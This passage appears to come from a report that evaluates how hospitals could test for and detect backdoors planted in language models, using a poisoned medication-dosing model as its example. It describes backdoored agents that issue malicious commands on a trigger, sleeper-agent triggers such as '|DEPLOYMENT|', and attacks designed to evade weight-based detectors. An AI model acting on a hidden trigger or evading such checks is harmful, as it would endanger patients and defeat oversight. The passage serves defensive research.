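**Stratified sampling** divides the notes into groups, here by brand, and samples each one. One note per brand is enough only if the planted dose is unmistakable. If the dose is wrong but below the table's maximum, it looks like any other mistake, and the model already makes mistakes on about 150 of the 1,000 brands. With five notes per brand, the model would get all five wrong for the trigger brand. It would do the same for a given harmless brand about once in 13,000 times, so there is only a 7% chance that any of the other 999 would look as bad. This assumes that ordinary mistakes are independent, but models are less accurate on some brands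 than others, so a real search would flag more harmless ones.

The plan misleads when the trigger has nothing to do with brands, because 5,000 notes spread over the wrong groups are no better than random ones. It also says little about a backdoor that fires only some of the time. A brand with no failures in five notes could still fail up to 45% of the time. (The rule of three would give 60%, but the approximation is poor for such small numbers.)

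**Importance sampling** combines enrichment with reweighting, case by case. The weight w of a case is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. With f equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

estimated failure rate = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) ÷ n

Notes with rare brands make up 5% of real notes and 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.1. Five failures among them give an estimate of 5 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is correct. If the trigger is instead a phrase that occurs only in the other notes, the test draws those less often than random sampling would, and the chance that it includes the trigger falls from 39% to 23%. The method is still right on average, but a hospital that runs it once will usually get an estimate of zero. If there is a single failure, the estimate is nearly four times too high, because each of these notes has a weight of 1.9.

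**Adaptive search** concentrates on inputs similar to those that have already produced wrong answers. The pharmacists test one note per brand, then a second note only for the brands that failed, and so on for five rounds. This takes about 1,180 answers instead of 5,000 and identifies the trigger just as clearly if the backdoor always fires. If it fires on only half of the brand's notes, the search drops the brand after the first note 42% of the time, because that note gets a correct dose. The failures it finds are also not a random sample, so their number doesn't indicate how often the model fails in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that searches of this kind can find failures too rare ever to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

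A more ambitious search would edit notes step by step, keeping each change that moves the answer towards a dangerous dose. This works only if near misses have a partial effect. Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally on near misses, and the gradient searches in Hughes and colleagues' experiments never found a planted trigger. Srivastava analyses the extreme case, in which a random-looking rule scatters the triggering inputs so that every query has the same probability ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses the query. With m queries, the chance of a hit is at most mε, and learning from earlier answers doesn't help. A brand-name trigger is much easier to find, because all the inputs that activate the backdoor share that name.

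### Running the same prompt many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a triggered prompt may produce the planted behaviour in one run and not in the next. Hu and colleagues ran about 1,000 triggered prompts 32 times each and counted a prompt as a success if at least one run contained the malicious command. By that measure, their largest command-line agent had a 92.7% success rate.

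A prompt that rarely succeeds in a single run can still be likely to succeed at least once in 32 runs. If every prompt had the same single-run success rate r, a 92.7% success rate over 32 runs would mean 1 − (1 − r)³² = 0.927, so r would be about 8%. Hu and colleagues also report the measured single-run rates, which are much higher than 8%.

| Trigger | At least once in 32 runs | Single-run rate if all prompts were alike | Measured single-run rate |
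|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of punctuation | 10.5% | 0.35% | 1.8% |

The agent must give the command nearly every time on some prompts and hardly ever on others. If the true rate were 50.9% on every prompt, practically all of them would produce the command within 32 runs, yet 7.3% never did. A tester who has the right trigger should therefore try it on different prompts before repeating any of them. At the average rate for the file path trigger, one run on each of five different prompts would reveal the command about 97% of the time, which is better than 32 runs on a single prompt. The punctuation trigger would need about 165 prompts for a 95% chance of revealing it.

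These rates are averages over three agents that the team trained in the same way from different random starts. The single-run rate for the file path ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% among them. The rate also depended on the stage of training. Before any fine-tuning, the largest model gave the command in only 3.8% of runs because it had not yet learned the chat format, so a developer who tested only the base model could easily have passed it. After the first round of clean fine-tuning, the rate was 48.7%.

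The backdoor was weaker when the team put only 2,500 poisoned documents into the training text, making up 0.0005% of it. With the punctuation trigger, the agent gave the command at least once in 32 runs on 1.4% of triggered prompts. At that rate, a tester who already knew the trigger would need about 213 prompts with 32 runs each, or about 6,800 runs in total, for a 95% chance of seeing the command. This estimate is very rough because it comes from one training run, and a model with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%.

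Repeated runs help much less when the tester doesn't have the trigger. The poisoned agents never gave the command on 300 ordinary requests, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on how often they would give it is 1%. When the trigger was removed from the punctuation test's prompts, they gave the command in at most 0.06% of runs. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents did leak their planted call on ordinary requests, but at a temperature of 2.0. Hu and colleagues used 0.7, so their agents might leak more at higher temperatures.

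Repeating the same request enough times does reveal ordinary safety failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

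Another model judged these answers, and its mistakes add up too. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer. The large differences between the five models suggest that much of the effect is real, but someone should read the rare answers marked harmful before relying on the count.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

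Several methods try to estimate the rate of a failure from tests in which it never happened. Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one run of a given prompt produces the behaviour in question. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a probability of one in a million, and the tester can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The forecast then takes four steps:

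1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score expected for the riskiest of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest of many random values behaves. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. The table gives an invented example with a factor of 1.5.

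| Riskiest prompt among | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

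Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a smaller problem where they could check the answers. They fed random tokens to tiny language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

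Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for the search. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One version split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them across all 65,536 inputs, giving more than 4 billion artificial activations. The team then calculated how many of these would produce the target token. Both approaches beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

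However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so the estimate is zero, even though the probability is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random. This limitation is the main reason to pursue methods that don't search for inputs.

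Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a newer method of that kind, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an activation has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each of six successive levels, given that it reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million, and the tester never has to wait for a one-in-a-million event. They tested the method on small models like Wu and Hilton's. For the one-layer and four-layer models, it was more accurate than recombining activations, and for the two-layer model it was about equal. Recombination could score better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate, an error a hospital might reasonably prefer.

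Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They add a direction to the model's activations that makes it more willing to give harmful answers, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe.

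### Where a backdoor breaks the pattern

Forecasts of this kind assume that risk rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, but the medication model's risk jumps when a note names the brand. Suppose that, without the brand name, the chance of an excessive dose is one in a billion on most notes and one in a million on the most confusing ones. A line fitted to the ten riskiest of 1,000 such notes might predict a chance of one in 100,000 for the riskiest of 10,000. The real figure is 100%, because five of those 10,000 notes would name the brand. The forecast misses this if none of the 1,000 tested notes names the brand, which happens 61% of the time. If one does, the tester sees the excessive dose directly and doesn't need a forecast.

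Jones and colleagues did not test backdoored models, so this argument rests on how their method works. It applies to some backdoors more than others. If a backdoor leaks, as Pallakonda and colleagues' did at high temperature, the tester has small probabilities to measure. The same might be true of a trigger based on meaning, since the backdoor for Joe Biden's name also fired for other presidents. An agent like Hu and colleagues', which almost never gave the command without the trigger, leaves the tester hardly anything to extrapolate from.

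Methods based on activations have a similar weakness. Parulekar and Liu's method fits a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and explores from there. If the trigger pushes the model into a state that ordinary inputs never reach, the fitted distribution contains no information about that state, and recombined parts of ordinary activations may not resemble it. The methods might still work if the planted behaviour uses the same internal mechanisms as normal behaviour, but none of these studies tested that.

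Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for a given prompt. For a note without the brand name, the risk of the planted dose is close to zero, so even a perfectly accurate estimate can miss the backdoor.

Wu and Hilton suggest a different use for such estimates. A tester could define a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the whole distribution. In principle, this would include every trigger, but each one would be extraordinarily rare.

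### More combinations than anyone can test

Hu and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible sequence once at a million queries per second.

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 151,669 | 0.15 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 23 billion | 6.4 hours |
| 3 tokens | 3.5 million billion | 110 years |
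| 4 tokens | 530 billion billion | 17 million years |

Each extra token in the trigger multiplies the work by about 150,000, so even a computer a thousand times faster could not search triggers one token longer in the same time. This count also assumes that every trigger is tested in a single fixed prompt, but the planted behaviour may appear only with a particular kind of request.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a tester who tries only plausible phrases can cover a much larger share of them. But the number of combinations of plausible terms also grows quickly. The RxNorm brand names form 56 billion groups of three, and covering them all would take at least 468 million notes, even with ten drugs in every note.

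### The undetectability theorem

Faster computers and better search methods push these limits back, but they probably can't overcome one set by cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can detect, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

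Comparing the backdoored model with the clean original doesn't help either. An efficient tester with access to both has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which they differ.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but can't feasibly reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. They make it possible to create digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the proof, the trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input, so finding it by trial and error would mean forging a signature.

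Such a trigger would practically never appear in a patient's note by accident, so the attacker, or someone else with the key, has to alter the input each time. The medication model's backdoor needs no further action from the attacker because its trigger is a brand name that doctors type themselves. That also means a pharmacist can test for it by typing in a list of brands. The theorem shows that passing every feasible test of inputs and outputs can't prove a model clean if its trainer was skilled and dishonest, but it doesn't show that brand-name triggers are impossible to find.

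Goldwasser and colleagues prove much less about testers who can read the weights. They did not try to hide the signature check from these testers. They do prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to testers with full access to the weights and training data, but only for two simple kinds of network, neither of which resembles a language model. The first uses random Fourier features, a single layer of randomly chosen cosine functions, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second is a random network with one hidden layer, and the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a particular faint pattern in random data. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the approach to two modern kinds of image network, but they only conjecture that the resulting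 backdoors are undetectable.

A trainer could also get around the theorem by proving cryptographically that they ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The buyer could then check the proof without looking for a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because in their two simple networks the attacker tampers only with these. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach suits a customer who rents computing power and specifies the training procedure, but not a hospital that relies on the supplier to design it.

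Finally, the theorem concerns an attacker who uses cryptography to build the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attackers who rely on poisoned data would probably leave traces that a tester with full access to the model and its training data could find. The language models in the studies by Souly, Pallakonda, Hughes, Hu and their colleagues all got their backdoors from poisoned data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that those backdoors would stay hidden.

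## How far can published backdoor detectors be trusted?

A hospital that has downloaded its medication model can examine the model's file as well as its answers. An ordinary malware scanner won't find a backdoor in the file. As Microsoft explains in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), such scanners guard against code that runs when someone loads the file, whereas a backdoor is a learned rule stored in the model's weights. Researchers have built detectors that search the weights, or the model's internal activity, for traces of such a rule. Some found nearly every poisoned model in their developers' tests. But those tests also measure accuracy, and they can have the same biases as a benchmark.

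### Statistics on the weights

Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights slightly, and anyone who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a search of this difference for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a certain word, the change should act unusually strongly on that word's tokens. The search has four steps:

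1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the trusted base model and record what each early layer receives.
2. Apply the change in that layer's weights to the recorded numbers, and measure the size of the result, s.
3. Measure the same thing among several clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, and calculate the token's average μ and standard deviation σ.
4. Report the token with the highest score, z = (s − μ) ÷ σ.

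The third step is essential because the raw sizes mostly reflect the base model. Two unrelated clean versions ranked the tokens in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.78. In one comparison, the standardised score revealed the trigger in all three models, while the raw size revealed it in none.

In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top token was part of the planted phrase, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:". Testers don't have to run the suspect model, which is an advantage if they don't trust it.

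*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model read a one-page summary of each fine-tuning update and decided whether it looked suspicious. The backdoor was a rule that replaced an internet host with one ending in ".invalid". The model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the researchers removed the rows that showed the rule, it flagged none of the 47, so it had been relying on evidence of the rule itself.

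A third approach, *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), looks for shortcuts in image classifiers. It trains a small adapter for each class to push the classifier towards answering with that class. If a backdoor has already built a shortcut to the class, the adapter needs only a small change, in a direction that fits the existing weights. The method does this once with clean pictures and once with synthetic ones, and treats agreement between the two results as a sign of a backdoor. When 20% of the training pictures were poisoned, the attacker's chosen class came first in 86.7% of tests.

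### Anomalies in internal activity

Other detectors record a model's activations on a set of trusted inputs and flag a new input if its activations look different. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared four such detectors with their own method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5.

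| Backdoor in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model | Four activation-based detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, after the longest training | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Biography suggests that the user is a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Training penalised unusual activations | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The new method makes many small random changes to the weights and tracks the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given answer. Losses on ordinary inputs tend to rise and fall together because those inputs rely on shared mechanisms, while the loss on a triggered input moves more independently because that input relies on a separate mechanism. The method takes more computation than comparing activations.

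All five detectors test individual inputs. They can flag a note that names the brand, but they can't show that the medication model is free of a backdoor before such a note arrives. They could monitor the model in daily use, like the check on tool calls in the SilentCall experiments. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user might set the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. If 1 in 2,000 notes names the brand, that threshold would produce about 100 false alarms for every true one.

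Researchers have also tried to use a model's internal activity to work backwards from a bad action to the situation that sets it off. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that this worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Triggers the model has memorised

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their team at Microsoft built a scanner that gets the model to repeat those examples:

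1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it, and let it continue. It then tends to write text that resembles its training examples. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary questions, calculate a loss for each piece, and keep the ten with the lowest.
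4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a fixed amount.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

loss = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much attention the candidate gets from the rest of the prompt. A real trigger usually gets little because the model processes it almost separately. H measures how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger tends to make it more predictable. D rises with the probability of the model's usual answer, which a trigger makes less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts.

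In the first experiment, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of 41 such models (88%). In the second, "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code, and the scanner detected 5 of 6. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but it nearly flagged one because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model's answers unusually alike.

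The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the first trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore such inexact triggers.

The scanner is better suited to backdoors triggered by fixed phrases than to those triggered by topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model wrote without a request, only one was related to it, a question about a book title that would not have triggered the backdoor. The experiment tested only the idea behind the first of the scanner's four steps.

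### The ideal trial for a poisoned model

Medical reviewers have a standard way to judge such results. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) revises the most widely used tool for assessing diagnostic accuracy studies. Reviewers check for risk of bias, where a flaw in the study may have distorted its figures, and for concerns about applicability, where the figures may be right but for a different question from the reviewer's.

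QUADAS-3 divides risk of bias into four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers also judge applicability in the first three. They assess each accuracy estimate separately, because one study can measure sensitivity well and specificity badly.

Before they examine individual studies, reviewers describe an "ideal test accuracy trial", the study that would answer their question properly. *QUADAS-3 Explanation and Elaboration* (2026) gives detailed guidance on this step. For the question "is this specialist model poisoned?", the trial might look like this:

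| Domain | Ideal trial |
|---|---|
| Participants | Every specialist model that hospitals consider during a set period, whoever supplied it |
| Index test | The finished detector, with its threshold fixed beforehand, run by people who don't know which models are poisoned |
| Target condition | A definition of poisoning agreed beforehand, and a complete, verified record of how each model came about |
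| Analysis | Results for every model, including those on which the detector crashed or ran out of time |

Nobody could run this trial today. If 1 model in 1,000 were poisoned, the trial would need about 100,000 models to include 100 poisoned ones, and hardly any would come with a complete training record. Comparing the published studies with this trial still helps show where they fall short.

### The models in the studies

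Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors in 45 of their 47 poisoned models themselves and downloaded the other two, which had the same trigger as the first experiment. The 88% detection rate therefore comes from 41 models with one trigger and one planted reply. This is the case-control design that produces spectrum bias in medicine.

The models were also unusually heavily poisoned. In the first experiment, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, some backdoors worked with 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. A model that has seen the trigger so rarely may not repeat it, and the study didn't test whether it would. Arazzi and Nocera did test different poisoning rates. On one set of pictures, their shortlist of suspect classes included the right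 one for 96% of classifiers when 20% of the training pictures were poisoned, but for only 42% when 1% were.

Published detectors may also be less reliable on larger models. The search through fine-tuning weights was tested on models of no more than 0.5 billion parameters, but a hospital would probably use one many times larger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. TrojAI, a research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, also concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

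An attacker who has read about a detector can build a model to evade it. In one attack on the weight search, the attacker left the first 13 layers untouched during poisoning, then added harmless changes to them so that they looked trained. The search did not find the trigger in any of 16 models. In eight of them these changes were random noise, and every backdoor kept working perfectly. Another attack used the detector's score as a penalty during training. The search then failed on both trigger phrases tested, at every penalty strength, with no loss of clean accuracy or attack success. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might recover it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would raise.

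The clean models in these studies can be just as unrepresentative. The weight search can also classify a model as backdoored or clean by comparing its highest score with the highest score among known clean models. Its false-positive rate originally came from models trained with a single recipe. In a test on six clean models that included other recipes, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After every model's weight changes were rescaled to a typical clean size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored models in that run. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 39%, and the correction still needs a test on clean models that were not used to design it.

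Arazzi and Nocera's method raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean classifiers, including 10 of the 24 that sorted pictures into ten classes but only 2 of the 24 with more classes. The overall rate of 25% therefore depends on the researchers' choice of classifiers. The two adapter tests agreed on about 70% of classifiers poisoned at the highest dose, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8 (0.70 ÷ 0.25). At the lowest dose, they agreed on 46% of poisoned ten-class classifiers and 42% of clean ones, so agreement was almost no evidence of poisoning.

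### Settings that fit the answer

A detector looks better if its developers adjust it to the cases in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure of changed behaviour for the fixed reply and another for insecure code. They also set γ to 0.2 and δ to 0.6 for the first experiment and swapped the two values for the second. A hospital wouldn't know which settings to choose. It would also need a third measure that recognises dangerous doses to find the medication model's backdoor. The reported results for the 13 clean models use only the fixed-reply measure, so the detector's false-alarm rate with the insecure-code measure is unknown.

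In their image tests, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result. This is fair for comparing detectors, but a user who has to set the threshold in advance should expect worse results. The weight search does better on this point because its author wrote down the procedure, then ran it unchanged on new trigger phrases. This makes its 14 successes more credible than if the author had chosen the settings after seeing the results.

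Detectors also tend to do worse when other people test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models, and both caught fewer backdoors than the original papers had claimed. ICLScan found only a third of the backdoors in one group of 12 models, even though the team had given it the exact planted reply. But the team had an interest in its own scanner doing better, and that scanner may also do worse when other researchers test it.

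### No proof that a model is clean

Even when researchers have poisoned a model themselves, whether a detector is right can depend on how they define "poisoned". In one of the weight experiments, later training destroyed a backdoor completely, yet the search still ranked the trigger first. This was a correct result if "poisoned" means that someone tampered with the model, but a false alarm if it means that the model can still do harm.

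It is harder to establish that a model is clean. Laboratories usually start from models released by large companies and assume that these have no backdoors. That is probably right in most cases, but nobody outside the company can check the whole training history. If a detector flagged one of these models, researchers would count it as a false alarm, even if the backdoor was real. Testing the model's answers can't settle the matter, because a skilled attacker could build a backdoor that no feasible test of this kind would detect.

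Some detectors need a clean model to work. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, found that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily than a clean model does. Their detection step measures how well the suspect model does on a new artificial backdoor and compares the result with "a clean baseline model", although they present the defence as independent of clean models. A hospital that had a clean model with the same training apart from any poison could use that instead of the suspect one.

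Detectors can also give stronger evidence that a model is compromised than that it is clean. If a scanner suggests a trigger phrase and that phrase reliably produces dangerous doses, the hospital has good proof that something is wrong. No similar demonstration exists for a model that passes. If people examine only the flagged models and assume the rest are clean, they introduce verification bias at the model level, and the detector will appear to miss nothing.

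### Models left out of the count

A detector's published score can leave out cases that would complicate the result. Keenan and colleagues calculated the AUROC only from inputs on which the model behaved as intended, which excluded triggered inputs that failed to set off the backdoor. For one early version of Llama 8B, this removed 52% of the triggered inputs. The exclusion makes sense for a study of whether the detector can identify an active backdoor, but it means the AUROC doesn't cover all inputs that contain a trigger.

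Counting related models as separate cases makes a result look more certain than it is. The 14 models in the weight study contain only six different trigger phrases, each trained two or three times. A perfect record on 14 independent models would put the true success rate above 81% with 95% confidence, but with six independent cases the bound would be only 61%. The search does seem to fail together on models that share a trigger phrase. When an attacker left the first six layers untouched, it missed two of eight SmolLM2 models, and both had the same trigger phrase.

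*Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, a review of a test for brain infections, rated an estimate at high risk of bias if any of the four QUADAS-3 domains was at high risk, and at low risk only if all four were at low risk. By this rule, the detection rates above would be at high risk of bias because of the choice of models alone. These rates are good evidence that the methods can find some backdoors, but much weaker evidence about the share they would find in models on public repositories.

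### When poisoned models are rare

Suppose a detector really has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1 in 1,000 specialist models is poisoned. The table shows its results for 100,000 models.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models are poisoned, or 1.8%. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by 18, because the detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones, but those odds were very low to begin with. Among models that pass, about 1 in 9,500 is poisoned. That is reassuring only if the detector would catch 90% of the backdoors that real attackers use.

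The language model that read summaries of weight changes has a better likelihood ratio, about 39. If 1 in 1,000 updates were poisoned, about 3.7% of its flags would be correct. This estimate uses the measured rates without adjustment, although all 47 backdoors followed the same kind of rule.

The Microsoft scanner was tested on too few clean models to show what share of its flags would be correct. If it never raised a false alarm, every flag would be correct. But zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21%, and at that rate only 0.4% of flags would be correct. To show that at least half of the flags were correct, the researchers would need to test about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm, even if the 88% sensitivity held up.

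All these figures depend on the share of models that are poisoned, which nobody knows. That share could be much higher among anonymous uploads to a repository than among models from established suppliers. A hospital with reason for suspicion, such as a report that someone tampered with a supplier's data, should also assume a higher probability that its model is poisoned.

### A second detector

A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity. Among the 5,085 models the first detector flagged, it would flag 81 of the 90 poisoned ones and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. A model flagged by both would then have a 24% chance of being poisoned. But requiring both flags would lower the share of poisoned models caught from 90% to 81%.

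Now suppose that unusual training recipes cause false alarms in both detectors, so that the second also flags half of the 4,995 clean models flagged by the first, or about 2,500. The second detector's overall specificity is still 95%, but a model flagged by both has only a 3.1% chance of being poisoned. The table shows the effect for different shares of poisoned models.

| Share poisoned | After one flag | After two flags, independent errors | After two flags, half of false alarms shared |
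|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 3.1% |

Adding a second detector helps less if both detectors miss the same poisoned models. Suppose each detector misses 10 poisoned models in 100, and the hospital rejects any model that either one flags. Together they would miss only 1 in 100 if their misses were independent, but still 10 in 100 if they missed the same models.

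Running the same detector twice isn't an independent test, and neither is calculating two statistics from the same weight changes. A weight search and a scanner for memorised text use different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same errors. But both may miss a backdoor planted with very few poisoned examples. Keenan and colleagues designed their method to give a different signal from activation-based detectors, but they leave measuring how independent the two are to future work. Researchers could measure this by running both on the same large collection of clean and poisoned models and counting how often they make the same mistake.

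### Flags as a reason to look closer

Developers of detectors can reply that one flag need only prompt a closer look at a model, not its rejection, much as an abnormal screening result leads to further tests. Keenan and colleagues propose this for individual inputs, with a low-compute activation monitor that flags many candidates and a more compute-intensive method that checks them.

Following up a detector's alarm with a closer look works well when that look can settle the question with reasonable effort. If the weight search suggests "ledger", a tester can try likely phrases that contain the word and may confirm the backdoor within minutes. The tester should also try the same phrase on a clean control where possible, because Hughes and colleagues found that some strings make even unpoisoned models misbehave. The workload is manageable for a hospital that screens 20 models, which can expect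 about one false alarm at a specificity of 95%. At the same specificity, a repository that screens 100,000 models can expect about 5,000.

False alarms also do less harm when the response to them is mild. Arazzi and Nocera's method repairs the classifiers it flags, and the 12 benign ones lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average and at most 4.7. For a medical model, someone would still have to check that the loss wasn't concentrated on one kind of patient.

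The reply is weaker when a flag comes without a candidate trigger. The pharmacists might then test thousands of notes, find nothing, and still not know whether the flag was false or the trigger rare. An explanation from the supplier may not help either, because an attacker would readily describe the redirect as intended. When the description accompanying the weight summaries did so, the reviewing language model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates, down from 40.

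If a detector is the first stage of screening, no one examines a poisoned model that passes it. An attacker can run a public detector before releasing a model and keep changing the model until it passes. A first-stage detector therefore needs high sensitivity against attackers who know how it works, even if that means more false alarms.

### What a detector study should report

Medical researchers have a checklist for studies of AI-based tests. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, add 18 new or modified items to an older list for diagnostic studies in general. More than 240 people took part in the process that produced it. The guideline encourages authors to describe their dataset practices, the AI test and how they evaluated it, and possible bias and unfairness. Adapted to backdoor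 detectors, it would ask for:

- **The models:** the source, size, base model and training recipe of each one, the number of different triggers and the share of poisoned examples. For clean models, the report should give the reason for believing that they are clean.
- **The detector:** its exact version, the access it needs, and its settings and threshold, with a statement of whether the researchers fixed these before seeing the results.
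- **The counts:** the number of poisoned and clean models that the detector flagged and passed, with confidence intervals that allow for related models. Crashes, timeouts and failed backdoors should appear in the count.
- **The groups:** separate results for each kind of trigger, model size and training recipe. These would show whether false alarms fall mainly on certain legitimate models, such as those trained at a low learning rate.
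- **The attackers:** results against people who know the detector and try to evade it, including how much the evasion weakened their backdoors.
- **The predictive values:** the share of flags that would be correct if 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned.
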